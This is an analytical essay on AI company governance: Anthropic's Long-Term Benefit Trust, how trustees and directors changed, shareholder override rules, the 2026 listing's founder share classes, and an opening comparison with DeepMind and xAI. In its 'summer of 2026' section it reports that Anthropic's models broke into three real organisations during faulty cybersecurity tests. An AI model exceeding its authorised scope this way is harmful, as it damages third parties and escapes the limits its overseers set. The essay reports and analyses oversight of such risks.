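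Anthropic phased in the trustees' power to elect directors. In 2023 they could fill one of the board's five seats. That number would rise to two and then to three, a majority, within four years, or sooner if the company reached certain fundraising milestones. At the same time Anthropic created a seat for its newer investors to fill. The company said it went slowly because it wanted to be able to correct an untested structure and thought young companies worked best with few people to answer to. Both reasons are sensible, but they hold only if danger grows no faster than the trustees' power, and Anthropic grew much faster than most companies do.

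The trustees also have some softer powers. The company must tell them in advance about certain actions. By loops' reading, these include handing a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the shares. The trustees can request company resources as well as information, although Anthropic may refuse if the cost or effort would be clearly unreasonable. Anthropic said when it announced a new trustee that they also advise the board and the company's leaders on how to get the benefits of advanced AI and reduce its risks.

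If the trustees learned that Anthropic was about to release a model they considered unsafe, they could first tell the chief executive, Dario Amodei. If he disagreed, they could turn to the directors they had elected, who could put the matter to a vote. The trustees could not tell those directors how to vote, because directors owe their duties to the company and its three-way balance of interests, but they could replace directors who ignored them. The company could release the model before the trustees had finished these steps.

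NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* concludes from the company's filings that the trustees also have no direct power to dismiss the chief executive and would have to work through the directors they elect.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the Trust as having the power to block important decisions. According to loops, the charter gives the trustees notice of such decisions and leaves it to their directors to stop them. An unpublished agreement might contain a veto, but the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed to sell shares to the public, describes only authority over directors. The reporter probably meant that the trustees could block a decision through the board.

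### Trustees who choose each other

The Trust has seats for five voting trustees. A Delaware trust company also serves as an administrative trustee, with narrow duties that keep the Trust under Delaware law. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then, the serving trustees have elected new ones, a process lawyers have compared to how directors of a nonprofit hospital elect new directors.

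The trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about each appointment and consider their views. They do not need the company's consent, but they depend on its goodwill for much of their information, and they would probably hesitate to appoint someone Amodei strongly opposed.

Trustees serve one-year terms. The lawyers present the short term as a form of accountability, because trustees must regularly decide whether each colleague should stay. It also lets a majority drop an awkward colleague by not re-electing them. A longer term would protect dissenters better but would also keep poor trustees in place for longer.

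### Four directors in two years

The trustees elected their first director, Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the software company Confluent, in May 2024. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed in May 2025, and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House, in February 2026. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined in April 2026. Anthropic's announcement of Liddell's appointment did not mention the Trust, so loops inferred that the Trust had chosen him because the other seats were already filled.

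The Trust elected its first director a year later than the 2021 plan envisaged, and its second a year after that. By the fourth election, the board had grown to seven seats. Narasimhan's arrival gave directors elected by the Trust a majority for the first time, about a year before the 2027 deadline. This counts somewhat in the trustees' favour, but it does not show that they filled each seat as soon as they could, because fundraising milestones could have entitled them to more seats much earlier.

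The larger board also left the majority at one seat, with four of seven instead of three of five. Kreps left in May 2026, apparently because of a conflict of interest, so the Trust's directors lost their majority within weeks of getting it.

All four had run or helped to run large organisations, and none was an AI researcher. This may be a response to OpenAI's crisis of 2023, in which the directors' inexperience counted against them. A chief executive will find it harder to impress or frighten someone who has run a big company, and Narasimhan has spent years in an industry where regulators can refuse to approve a product. By October 2026, The Standard reports, Hastings was the lead independent director, and Narasimhan and Liddell made up the board's committee on safety and risk. So the trustees had put both members of that committee on the board and could replace either of them.

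### Nine trustees, one of whom stayed

The trustees' own seats have emptied faster than they have filled.

| Trustee | Background | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 | Still serving in October 2026 |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of the antipoverty group Evidence Action | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US | 2023 | January 2026 |
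| Jason Matheny | Head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute | 2023 | December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | 2023 | April 2024 |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security | June 2025 | Still serving in October 2026 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former justice of the California Supreme Court | January 2026 | August 2026 |
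| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the Federal Reserve | July 2026 | Still serving in October 2026 |
| Chris Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | October 2026 | Still serving in October 2026 |

The Trust has not had five trustees since December 2023. It had three from April 2024 until Fontaine joined in June 2025. It was back to three in January 2026, when Bahl and Robinson finished their terms and Cuéllar joined, as CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust* reported. Bernanke became the fourth trustee in July, and Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust* relayed that a fifth would follow, but Cuéllar left in August. Stubbs filled one of the two empty seats on 21 October, according to Kahn's *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026).

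With only three trustees, two could have chosen most of the board of a company worth nearly a trillion dollars, if a simple majority decides. A small group can work well, but it is easier to win over, and it loses a third of its members when one person leaves.

Cuéllar left the Trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, which raises a harder question about trustees' independence. Anthropic insists that trustees have no financial stake in the company, and Cuéllar had none as a trustee. When he joined the Trust, he planned to return to Stanford University, and nothing suggests that he went easy on Anthropic in the hope of a job. But the prospect of a job is also a stake, and neither Anthropic's 2023 description of the Trust nor its lawyers' description mentions a rule against hiring trustees. Making trustees wait two or three years after leaving before they could work for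 Anthropic would be a small burden on the company and would remove the suspicion that they were lenient in the hope of a job.

### Three votes against three

Kreps's seat was still empty on 7 October 2026, when loops described the board. Six directors remained. The Trust had appointed Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, held the two seats filled by common shareholders, and Yasmin Razavi held the investors' seat. The charter allowed the chief executive to break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter.

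If management had asked this board to approve a model's release, and the Trust's three directors had voted against it while the other three voted in favour, Amodei could have cast the deciding vote for it. On most boards the tied motion would have failed. Amodei could also have defeated a proposal by the Trust's directors for three more months of testing. With a fourth director chosen by the Trust and voting with its other three, the board would have rejected the release and approved the extra testing, each by four votes to three.

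A vote to dismiss Amodei might have gone differently. His obvious conflict of interest would have prevented him from breaking the tie, and if he had also had to stay out of the vote, three directors could have outvoted two. The Trust's directors may therefore have had a better chance of removing the chief executive than of delaying one of his models.

The example simplifies how boards behave. Directors usually discuss a question until most of them agree, and Razavi might well have sided with the Trust's directors, since investors also lose money when a model causes a disaster. But the trustees were meant to have a majority they could rely on when directors could not agree, and they lacked one for at least four months.

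Filling the seat was up to the trustees. A good replacement takes time to find, particularly one without business ties to a company that has so many customers. But the trustees can remove directors as well as elect them, so nothing in the published design would have prevented them from electing a temporary director in June and a permanent one later.

### Whether shareholders can abolish the Trust

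The most persistent criticism of the Trust concerns a clause that its designers call a failsafe, which lets a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The share of votes required rises over time. Morley and colleagues also describe two other ways to amend those powers. The trustees and the shareholders can agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also do so until the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. That option presumably had to end then because the trustees could otherwise have expanded the Trust's powers with directors they had chosen.

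*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critique published on an online forum, cites the failsafe to argue that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything its shareholders disliked. The failsafe could matter even if shareholders never used it. Trustees who expected shareholders to abolish the Trust after one unpopular decision might avoid making that decision, and outsiders would see no sign of conflict.

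How serious the threat is depends on how large a majority the rule requires and who holds the votes. If the rule required two-thirds, a few large investors and some of the staff might reach it together. If it required 85%, anyone with just over 15% of the votes could protect the Trust alone. Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers gave the figure when they introduced the Trust. Outsiders also could not tell who might assemble the votes, because some investors' shares carried votes and others did not.

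The same critic later obtained the company's charter and analyzed it in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, but learned less from it than hoped. On this reading, most of the shareholders' power over the Trust would come from the trust agreement, a separate contract that Anthropic had not published. The critic was especially worried about certain shareholders' right to enforce the Trust in court, and admitted to lacking the legal training to spot a well-hidden loophole.

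The worry about enforcement is probably exaggerated but not baseless. Enforcers normally make trustees obey a trust's terms and have no authority to overrule a lawful decision. But this Trust's purpose includes profit as well as safety, so shareholders could argue in court that trustees who appointed very cautious directors had neglected profit. This would be hard to prove, but defending against even a weak lawsuit takes time and money.

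By October 2026 the charter gave shareholders no way to override the trustees, loops found. Converting the Class T share into an ordinary one required the Trust's consent as well as large majorities of several other classes. This is hard to reconcile with the lawyers' account that the charter and the trust agreement followed the same rules for amendment. Anthropic may have changed the charter since 2023, or the trust agreement may oblige the trustees to consent once enough shareholders have voted. The charter also refers to a voting agreement that the Trust has apparently signed. That agreement could restrict which directors the trustees may elect, loops says, and ruling this out would require reading it.

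Anthropic answers such criticism by calling the Trust an experiment. In 2023 it described the structure as a hypothesis and declined to recommend it to other companies. Its founders wanted a structure that would be hard to undo when the stakes were high, but they doubted that they would get a new kind of institution right the first time. As a compromise, they included a failsafe with a rising threshold. The lawyers add that the failsafe protects shareholders from trustees who might misuse their position. Jesse Fried and his co-author prefer Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's because of the failsafe, which Fortune (2026) calls a "kill switch".

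This defence justifies letting investors abolish the trust better than it justifies hiding the terms. Investors who put billions into a company can reasonably ask for some protection against five trustees they don't know, and a very large majority is hard to gather quickly or in secret. "Powerless" is therefore too strong a word for a trust that elected four directors and that, as far as outsiders know, nobody tried to abolish. But rivals would have gained nothing from learning the size of the required majority. By keeping it private for years, Anthropic asked the public to rely on a safeguard whose strength only insiders could judge. OpenAI's contract with its safety committee raises a similar problem because it is unpublished.

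The new voting rules that came with Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 changed who can overrule the Trust and made much more of the arrangement public.

### Trustees without an AI safety researcher

Christiano was the only one of the nine trustees whose main work was technical research on keeping AI systems under human control. He left in April 2024, around the time he joined the US government's AI Safety Institute, and since September 2026 he has sat on OpenAI's safety committee. Anthropic never replaced him with another such researcher. Its October 2026 filing still listed AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise.

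The blogger thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees' backgrounds support this view. Shah runs a global health organisation, and Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Bernanke led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis. Stubbs helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and he advises the US government on defence and technology as a member of JASON, a group of scientists.

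There is a reasonable case for such a group, whose main job is to pick directors. For that, the trustees need to judge character and know how institutions fail. Bernanke has seen a crisis overtake a complicated system that experts thought safe, and Stubbs can tell strong evidence from weak. Under the 2023 terms, the trustees can ask the company for resources, which could include technical staff.

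But besides choosing directors, the trustees have to decide whether a director has handled a safety question badly, and for that they need some way to judge the technical claims behind it. The company's staff would usually explain those claims to them, and those staff work for the people whose decisions are in doubt. A trustee with Christiano's training could ask better questions and notice an evasive answer. With one seat still open after Stubbs's appointment, the trustees could appoint someone with that training without changing any rule.

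### The safety policy of February 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will manage the dangers of more capable models. Anthropic introduced the first version in 2023 together with the Trust, and *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes both. That version committed Anthropic to pause work on more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Only the board could change the policy, after consulting the trustees.

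On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped the pledge. The company would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. Instead, it promised plans for improving its safety work and regular reports on risk.

The argument for the change is that a pause by one company does little good if less careful rivals carry on, and may do harm if they take the lead. A trustee could accept this in good faith. The argument against it is that a promise to pause matters most when commercial pressure to continue is strongest. A pause that depends on being ahead of competitors would not hold under that pressure, which the founders expected when they set up the Trust.

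The trustees' purpose does not settle which view is right, because it requires balancing several interests without ranking them. In any case, the trustees had little formal power to block the change. A right to be consulted lets trustees argue before a vote but not stop it. The Trust's directors did not have a majority until Narasimhan joined in April. At most three of the directors in office that February owed their seats to the Trust, and Liddell had joined only days earlier. The Trust itself had three members, one of whom, Cuéllar, had joined the month before. If all three had opposed the change, they could have tried to persuade the board or threatened to replace the Trust's directors, but they did not control enough votes to defeat it.

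That weakness makes it more important to know what the trustees advised. If they had published their advice, whether or not they supported the new policy, outsiders could have seen how an independent body weighed a safety promise against a commercial risk. A public objection would also have embarrassed the company, which is one of the few ways people who can only advise can apply pressure.

### The summer of 2026

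At the end of July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during faulty cybersecurity tests dating back to April. In August it said it had stopped external tests of this kind and paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

As with OpenAI's July breach, a power over releases would not have helped. The events that trigger advance notice to the Trust, as loops describes them, don't obviously include a test that goes wrong. The trustees' best tool was their right to information, but they would have needed to know that something was worth asking about, and the earliest break-in happened months before Anthropic announced it. Knowing when the trustees first heard of it would help a good deal in judging whether that right works in practice.

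The Trust was also short of people at the time. Bernanke had just joined in July, Cuéllar left in August, and the board seat that Kreps had given up in May was still empty. The trustees had to monitor a serious safety failure, look for two new colleagues and fill the board vacancy while the company prepared to go public.

The August pause shows that Anthropic's managers would accept some delay for safety's sake, but it is little evidence of whether the Trust could make unwilling managers slow down. In September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. By thezvi's reading of the October filing, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow development only together with them. In the filing, Anthropic also warns investors that it may delay or give up opportunities because of its public benefit purpose, as NDTV Profit notes. Together,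 these positions leave the board to decide when a danger is serious enough for Anthropic to stop alone.

If the board had split on that question in the summer of 2026, the vote would have been three to three. If the Trust's directors had wanted a longer pause than Amodei did, he could have cast the deciding vote against them.

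## Anthropic's 2026 stock market listing: founders' votes beside the Trust

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The Trust kept its main power, choosing most of the directors, but Anthropic gave its seven co-founders a majority of the votes on general shareholder matters. Who can overrule the Trust also seems to have changed. Under the 2023 terms, a very large majority of shareholders could do so. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the October 2026 prospectus that the founders and employees together now can.

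### Five classes of shares

An ordinary share gives its owner a vote and a claim on profits. Anthropic separates these rights in what it calls "a novel capital and corporate governance structure" with five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share; together 49.9% on general matters | Full |
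| N | Mainly strategic business partners, such as Google and Amazon | None, unless the law requires a vote | The same as Class A |
| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes most of the directors | None |
| F | Founder LLC, the founders' company (one share) | 50.1% on general matters, including the other directors' seats | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

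Class N shares let a large partner own part of Anthropic without a say in how it is run. If the partner sells to an unrelated buyer, the shares generally turn into Class A shares and gain votes. The Class F share always carries 50.1% of the general vote, so the conversion doesn't weaken the founders and only spreads the remaining 49.9% over more shares.

### A late addition

Anthropic's first plan for the listing left control with the Trust and had no founder share. A later draft added one, Class F. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a newsletter by a lawyer who takes companies public, compares the seven drafts that Anthropic filed.

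The share was in a draft that Reuters had seen by 28 September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. One of the Trust's four board seats was empty then, so its directors lacked the majority needed to refuse the plan. Those directors may have welcomed it, and the Amodeis might have been excluded from any vote because of their personal interest. But this was the biggest change to the balance of power around the Trust since 2023, and investors and the public would have learned a good deal from a published opinion by the trustees.

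Founders who want this kind of control have good reason to get it before a listing. The Legal 500 points to Cloudflare, an internet services company whose founders tried to add control seven years after going public and ended up in the Delaware Court of Chancery. A shareholder has also sued over Meta's plan to preserve Mark Zuckerberg's control. Anthropic's investors, by contrast, could read about the founder share on the cover of the prospectus before they bought. The newsletter says "the price will reflect it, and that is the bargain". This is a good answer to a shareholder who complains later, but a weaker one to the public, whom the Trust exists to protect and who had no part in the bargain.

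### How the founders' votes work

Anthropic recalculates the number of votes carried by the founders' Class F share for each shareholder vote, as Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains. If the Class A shares carry 1,000 votes, the founders' share carries about 1,004, which is 50.1% of the total. If Anthropic then issued shares with another 500 votes, the founders' share would rise to about 1,506. The founders would therefore win even if every Class A holder opposed them. Anthropic warns buyers that they cannot change the outcome of a vote or a director's election "regardless of how they vote", according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*.

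The founders also own Class A shares, which each can vote as they like. Financial Express lists 241 million to 245 million for each founder at the end of September, including some stock options. At the offer price of $83, Dario Amodei's holding was worth about $20 billion and the seven holdings together about $141 billion, or roughly 9% of the company. If they all voted these shares the same way, that would add about five percentage points to the founders' 50.1%. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

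Each of the seven founders has one vote in Founder LLC, regardless of how many shares they own. Four founders can therefore direct the Class F share on most questions, although some decisions need a larger majority. Amodei and his sister Daniela have two votes between them, so they need two more for a majority. At SpaceX, by contrast, Elon Musk holds control alone.

It is less certain how much the other five would restrain Amodei. The Straits Times describes the founders as a close-knit group of executives who left OpenAI in 2020 and have stayed united since. Because they agree with each other and work under him, they are unlikely to outvote him often. They might if they thought he had become dangerous, and no outsider would be better placed to notice. The company chose the group's members. Benjamin Mann, who has worked there since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, is not one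 of them.

Seven votes can't tie on a yes-or-no question unless someone abstains or leaves. If the founders reach no majority, the Class F share generally votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares, subject to a quorum. Suppose six founders split three to three over selling the company, and Class A holders favour the sale by 70% to 30%. The Class F share would also split 70 to 30, and the sale would have a majority. The Legal 500 praises this rule, which gives the tie-breaker to the public. But if the founders were evenly divided over a choice between safety and money, the decision would go to the shareholders most likely to care about money.

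A founder can lose membership in Founder LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause", The Straits Times reports. The rule about sales is a reasonable way to keep the votes with people who are still committed, but it also keeps their wealth tied to the share price. If "cause" covered dismissal from a job at Anthropic, a chief executive might be able to remove an opponent by firing him.

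As founders leave, fewer people control the same 50.1%. With five left, three would make a majority, and with three left, two would. If the Amodeis were among the last three, they could direct the bloc together.

### Four seats against three

The Trust elects and removes four of the seven directors. Holders of Class A and Class F shares elect the other three together, so the founders decide who fills those seats. The three are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and a third person whom the draft did not name. Common shareholders used to elect two directors. Yasmin Razavi's seat was reserved for investors, and the new structure has no such seat.

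With all four seats filled, the Trust's directors could delay a release or dismiss the chief executive by four votes to three. The founders' 50.1% vote could not stop them, because it doesn't extend to the Trust's seats. The Trust was weaker in the summer, when its directors were only three of six and Amodei could break a tie.

The margin is still one seat, so an unfilled vacancy would remove it again. Thezvi also describes one of the Trust's four seats as "trickier" than the others, and the prospectus states only that the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove these directors. A condition on even one of those seats would leave the Trust with reliable control of only three of the seven, a minority.

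The best argument for the new structure is that the founders and the Trust each hold something like a veto over the largest corporate decisions. Under Delaware law, the board must propose a merger or a change to the company's charter, and the shareholders must then approve it. Giving up PBC status would therefore require both the approval of the board, where the Trust's directors are the majority, and the founders' votes. Public investors could not do it even if they all agreed.

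Decisions about AI models do not go to shareholders, so no such double approval protects them. They depend mostly on the four directors chosen by the Trust, and on whatever power the founders have to overrule the Trust.

### Overruling the Trust

The 2023 failsafe gave power to shareholders. loops did not find it in the charter in force on 7 October and expected Anthropic to amend that charter again just before the listing.

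Thezvi thinks the founders, "with the employees", can now overrule the Trust. Employees would do this through Class E, which votes only on limited matters. Each employee's votes in that class depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. Libnanews adds that the conditions for amending the Trust's share are separate from the rules for general votes, and that some decisions inside Founder LLC need more than a simple majority.

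How easily the founders and employees could act depends on the size of those majorities. If four founders and half the Class E votes were enough, Amodei could start with his sister, two other founders and the most generous of his staff. If the rule required six founders and three-quarters of the Class E votes, two founders or a quarter of the employees' votes could protect the Trust. A long waiting period would also help the trustees by giving them time to explain themselves.

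The change in who holds this power matters as much as the number. When outside shareholders could override the Trust, it was most at risk from investors who found it too cautious. Jesse Fried treated that as a merit, since it made guardians answerable to people who would bear the cost of their mistakes. Founders and employees also bear some of that cost, but they include the people the trustees are supposed to supervise. In any vote that counts the Class F share in full, outside investors need the founders' support. The headline on Gioino's article, which describes a safety mission that Wall Street can veto, therefore no longer seems quite right unless the trust agreement keeps a separate way for investors to override the Trust.

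OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 shows why this might matter. The directors dismissed a chief executive whom most of the staff wanted back, and the staff had to threaten to leave because they had no vote. If the Trust's four directors dismissed Amodei while the other founders and most employees supported him, then on thezvi's reading his supporters could lawfully overrule the Trust and restore him, without needing job offers from another company.

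A formal vote might still be better than a threat to resign. It takes longer, and the directors could use the time to publish their evidence, which OpenAI's directors failed to do. Founders who needed the employees' agreement could not act alone. Employees who work on the models may be the first to recognise a reckless decision, and they can withhold their votes more easily than they can quit.

It is unclear whether employees would use the power this way. Giving votes to people who have pledged their shares favours those who have given up some personal gain, probably to reward commitment to the mission. But someone who has promised shares to a charity still has reason to want them to be valuable. The largest pledges also probably come from early employees with the most shares, who have worked longest with the founders. OpenAI's Foundation has the same mixture of motives on a larger scale,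 because it gives away money that depends on the company's success.

### When the founders have gone

The founder share has no expiry date, but it ends if the number of eligible founders stays below three for 90 days in a row. Anthropic then starts a 450-day transition, after which it takes back the Class F share without paying for it. Other events, such as the dissolution of Founder LLC, can also end the arrangement. According to The Straits Times' account of the earlier draft, successors count as well as the original founders, so a founder's departure might not reduce the number if a successor takes their place.

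Class E expires along with Class F, according to thezvi. The founders and employees would therefore lose their joint power over the Trust. If the Trust's share is still in place, the Trust keeps its four seats, and the Class A shareholders, including the public, then elect the other three directors and decide general questions.

Directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, according to the Reuters report in KSL.com's *Who controls powerful AI?* Only some seats on a staggered board come up for election each year, so a new majority shareholder needs several annual meetings to replace the directors. If one of the three ordinary seats came up each year, a buyer of most of the Class A shares would need three meetings to win them all, and would still face the Trust's four directors. Investors dislike staggered boards because they protect bad directors as well as good ones. Here the staggered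 terms would give the Trust time to organise against a takeover when it no longer had the founders' help.

Once enough founders leave, the Trust would be the strongest single force in Anthropic, since its members would choose their own successors and a majority of the board. Thezvi concludes that the Trust will then run the company. That may overstate its power, because trustees only choose directors, and directors have to rely on managers. Still, Fried and Reiter's worry about guardians who answer only to themselves would apply more strongly than it does now.

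The Trust may reach its full strength too late to be useful. Thezvi expects the founders' control to end well after the date when Anthropic anticipates the singularity, the point when AI improves itself so quickly that nobody can predict what follows. If leaders were ever able to use AI systems to escape other people's control, it would most likely be during that period, while the founders still held their votes and could overrule the Trust with the employees' help. The founders could leave earlier than expected, though. Seven people in a fast-moving industry will not all stay indefinitely, and the transition starts once five have left without successors.

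### The exemptions of a controlled company

Anthropic counts as a controlled company under Nasdaq rules. The Legal 500 attributes this to the founder share, and notes that issuing it just before the offering put the controlled-company exemptions in place from the first day of trading. But UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays a CNBC report on the prospectus, attributes the status to the Trust's power to elect most of the board. That account follows the prospectus more closely, so the status probably doesn't depend on the founders.

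The exemptions cover the rules requiring independent nominations, a majority of independent directors, and independent control of executive pay, but not the rule requiring an independent audit committee. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and board chair, sits on the nominating committee, according to KSL.com. An ordinary listed company would normally have to keep her off that committee. She may serve on it because of the Trust, which was created to be independent of management.

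The practical effect on board seats is limited, because the trustees choose four directors and the founders' votes decide the rest. Her seat could matter more if the committee also proposes members for the board's other committees, as nominating committees at many companies do. These include the safety and risk committee, which has two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both of whom the Trust chose as directors. The Trust's four directors could reject an unsuitable proposal if they voted together. But most boards approve committee assignments without objection, so an executive who helps draw up the list could influence who serves.

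Anthropic did not have to use this exemption. It could leave nominations to independent directors and remain a controlled company. The founders would lose almost nothing, because they would still elect three directors. This would show that the exemption exists to protect the Trust and not the executives.

### Pressure that needs no votes

Investors can't outvote the founders, but some have other ways to influence the company. The exhibits to the prospectus, which Rijo describes, allow Google to tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Amazon accepted a 12% cap on its stake. Broadcom, a chip company, has agreed to buy $42 billion of notes whose 9% interest is added to the debt instead of paid in cash. If Anthropic drew the whole sum at once, it would owe about $3.8 billion more after a year.

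Class N shares do not loosen agreements like these. A revenue target can affect a release date more directly than a vote at an annual meeting, because a company that misses the target may lose the money tied to it. Anthropic has also promised to spend about $450 billion on cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, and most of the contracts cannot be cancelled. The contracts include $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft, owed "regardless of actual usage". A long pause would reduce Anthropic's income without reducing what it owes.

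However, Anthropic is unusually rich. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. If Anthropic spread its cloud payments evenly, these reserves would cover them for two to three years without any revenue. It also made an operating profit of $1 billion in the second quarter. It therefore doesn't need to please investors to pay next year's salaries. If a director proposed a three-month delay and was warned that it would ruin the company, the director could reasonably point to these reserves.

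The founders' own strategy may add as much pressure as the investors do. According to thezvi, the core of the business plan is recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals without it. People who believe this have reason to hurry even if shareholders don't push them.

### A shield for the mission or for the founders

Frazier (2026) and his fellow law scholar Roberto Tallarita discussed the filing as an experiment in corporate governance in the 10 November episode of *Lawfare Daily*, "Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure". The founder share is a direct response to the conflict in that title, but it does much less about the conflict between the founders and anybody who might need to restrain them.

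The argument for shielding the company from stock market investors is that they have a short-term interest in sales and no particular duty to the rest of humanity. Anthropic's prospectus warns them that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with their "short, medium or long-term financial interests". It also cites money the company chose not to make by limiting access to Mythos Preview, a model with powerful cybersecurity abilities, and by not building image and video generators so that it could use the computing power for research and safety. These examples offer modest support, because image generators also use computing power that earns more elsewhere, and managers made both choices before there was a founder share to protect them.

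Popular AI (2026) argues in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the structure could protect long-term research from demands for faster returns, but that it leaves a small group to decide on safety, access and acceptable uses of Claude for years. Customers and shareholders have little say in those decisions.

Outside shareholders sometimes push for safety, although supporters of the shield tend to assume they push only for profit. The Straits Times reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholder activists who had tried to raise the issue at its annual meetings. Those shareholders were right to worry, but a founder with enough votes could ignore them. Anthropic's shareholders could be in the same position if they raised a concern about a model. They could sue if they owned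 enough stock, but the courts defer to a PBC's board on how it balances its interests.

The founders also have a personal financial stake that the trustees lack. They have pledged to give 80% of their Anthropic equity to charitable causes, an exceptional promise and some evidence of sincerity. But if Dario Amodei gave away 80% of a holding worth $20 billion, he would keep $4 billion. If the share price fell by a quarter after a cautious decision, he would lose $1 billion of his own money and $4 billion of what he had promised to charity, though neither loss would necessarily change his mind.

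According to UA.News, Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that the interests of the Trust, Founder LLC and individual founders may differ from those of other shareholders. For everyone else, a disagreement between the founders and the Trust matters more. If they disagreed about a merger or a change of purpose, the resulting stalemate would leave the mission unchanged. If they disagreed about a dangerous release, the Trust's directors would prevail at first, and the result would then depend on whether the founders could win over enough employees.

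Both readings are correct, but about different threats. The founders and the Trust reinforce each other against a hostile bidder or impatient fund managers, and I expect the mission to survive most such attacks. Protection against a single executive depends on how independent his co-founders are, which outsiders can only guess. Protection is weakest when founders and employees agree with each other, because the Trust then has to rely on persuading people whose work and savings depend on the company it wants to slow down.

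Anthropic could reduce this weakness without giving investors more power. It could suspend the override for a fixed period after the board dismisses a chief executive or blocks a release, so that nobody could use it while the dispute was most heated. It could also require that every employee receive the trustees' reasons before a vote. The founders and staff could still remove trustees who had clearly gone wrong.

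### The first days of trading

The founders' votes and the Trust's powers had little time to affect the company in the weeks after 19 November. Newly listed companies usually hold their first annual meeting the following year, so the first routine election in which the Class F share counts will probably be in 2027. The Trust can act sooner because it doesn't need a shareholders' meeting to choose its directors.

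Some insiders have already sold shares. On 27 November, Anthropic's chief financial officer used options to buy 830,000 shares at $1.299 each and sold them for about $90 to $92 each (Rao, 2026, *SEC Form 4*). He received about $75 million and kept more than two million shares and options on 11.1 million more. Such sales are normal after a listing and don't indicate a dispute over safety.

Employees may have a lot of money at stake if they are ever asked to choose between the founders and the Trust. Anthropic lets most holders sell only after 180 days, but it allowed directors, officers and certain employees to sell a portion from the first day, according to The Legal 500. It tied larger share releases to its earnings announcements, and the founders can sell some of their shares after the first-quarter results. If the Trust's directors wanted to delay a major model in the spring of 2027, many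 of their colleagues would be waiting to sell shares at the time.

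## Google DeepMind and xAI: independent control refused, public benefit status dropped

Google DeepMind and xAI have nothing comparable to OpenAI's Foundation or Anthropic's Trust. Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, is a unit of Google, which turned down requests from DeepMind's founders for independent control. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, began as a public benefit corporation, gave up that status in 2024 and now belongs to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Comparing these two developers with OpenAI and Anthropic gives some idea of what an independent body adds, though the four companies also differ in many other ways.

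### What DeepMind's founders obtained in 2014

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. Google bought it in January 2014 for $600 million, according to Hodson's 2019 article *DeepMind and Google*, which draws on 25 mostly anonymous sources. The founders were in a strong position because they had cash, a plan to fund their research by making games, and another potential buyer. The Information's *News Bulletin* reported on 26 January 2014 that Google had beaten Facebook to the deal and was creating an ethics board.

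Hodson reports that before the sale, the two companies signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior London barristers had drafted. It gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that technology might exist, so Google could not take it over by itself despite owning the company. Hodson's source called the agreement solid legal protection, but DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about it.

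The board's power depended on AGI existing, and Hodson does not report who would decide that it did. A model can be dangerous long before everyone agrees to call it AGI. Another source told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board, so it was independent of Google but not of DeepMind's management. If the contract worked as described, it protected AGI from Google's commercial interests partly by leaving it with the people building it, which gave Google a legitimate reason to be wary.

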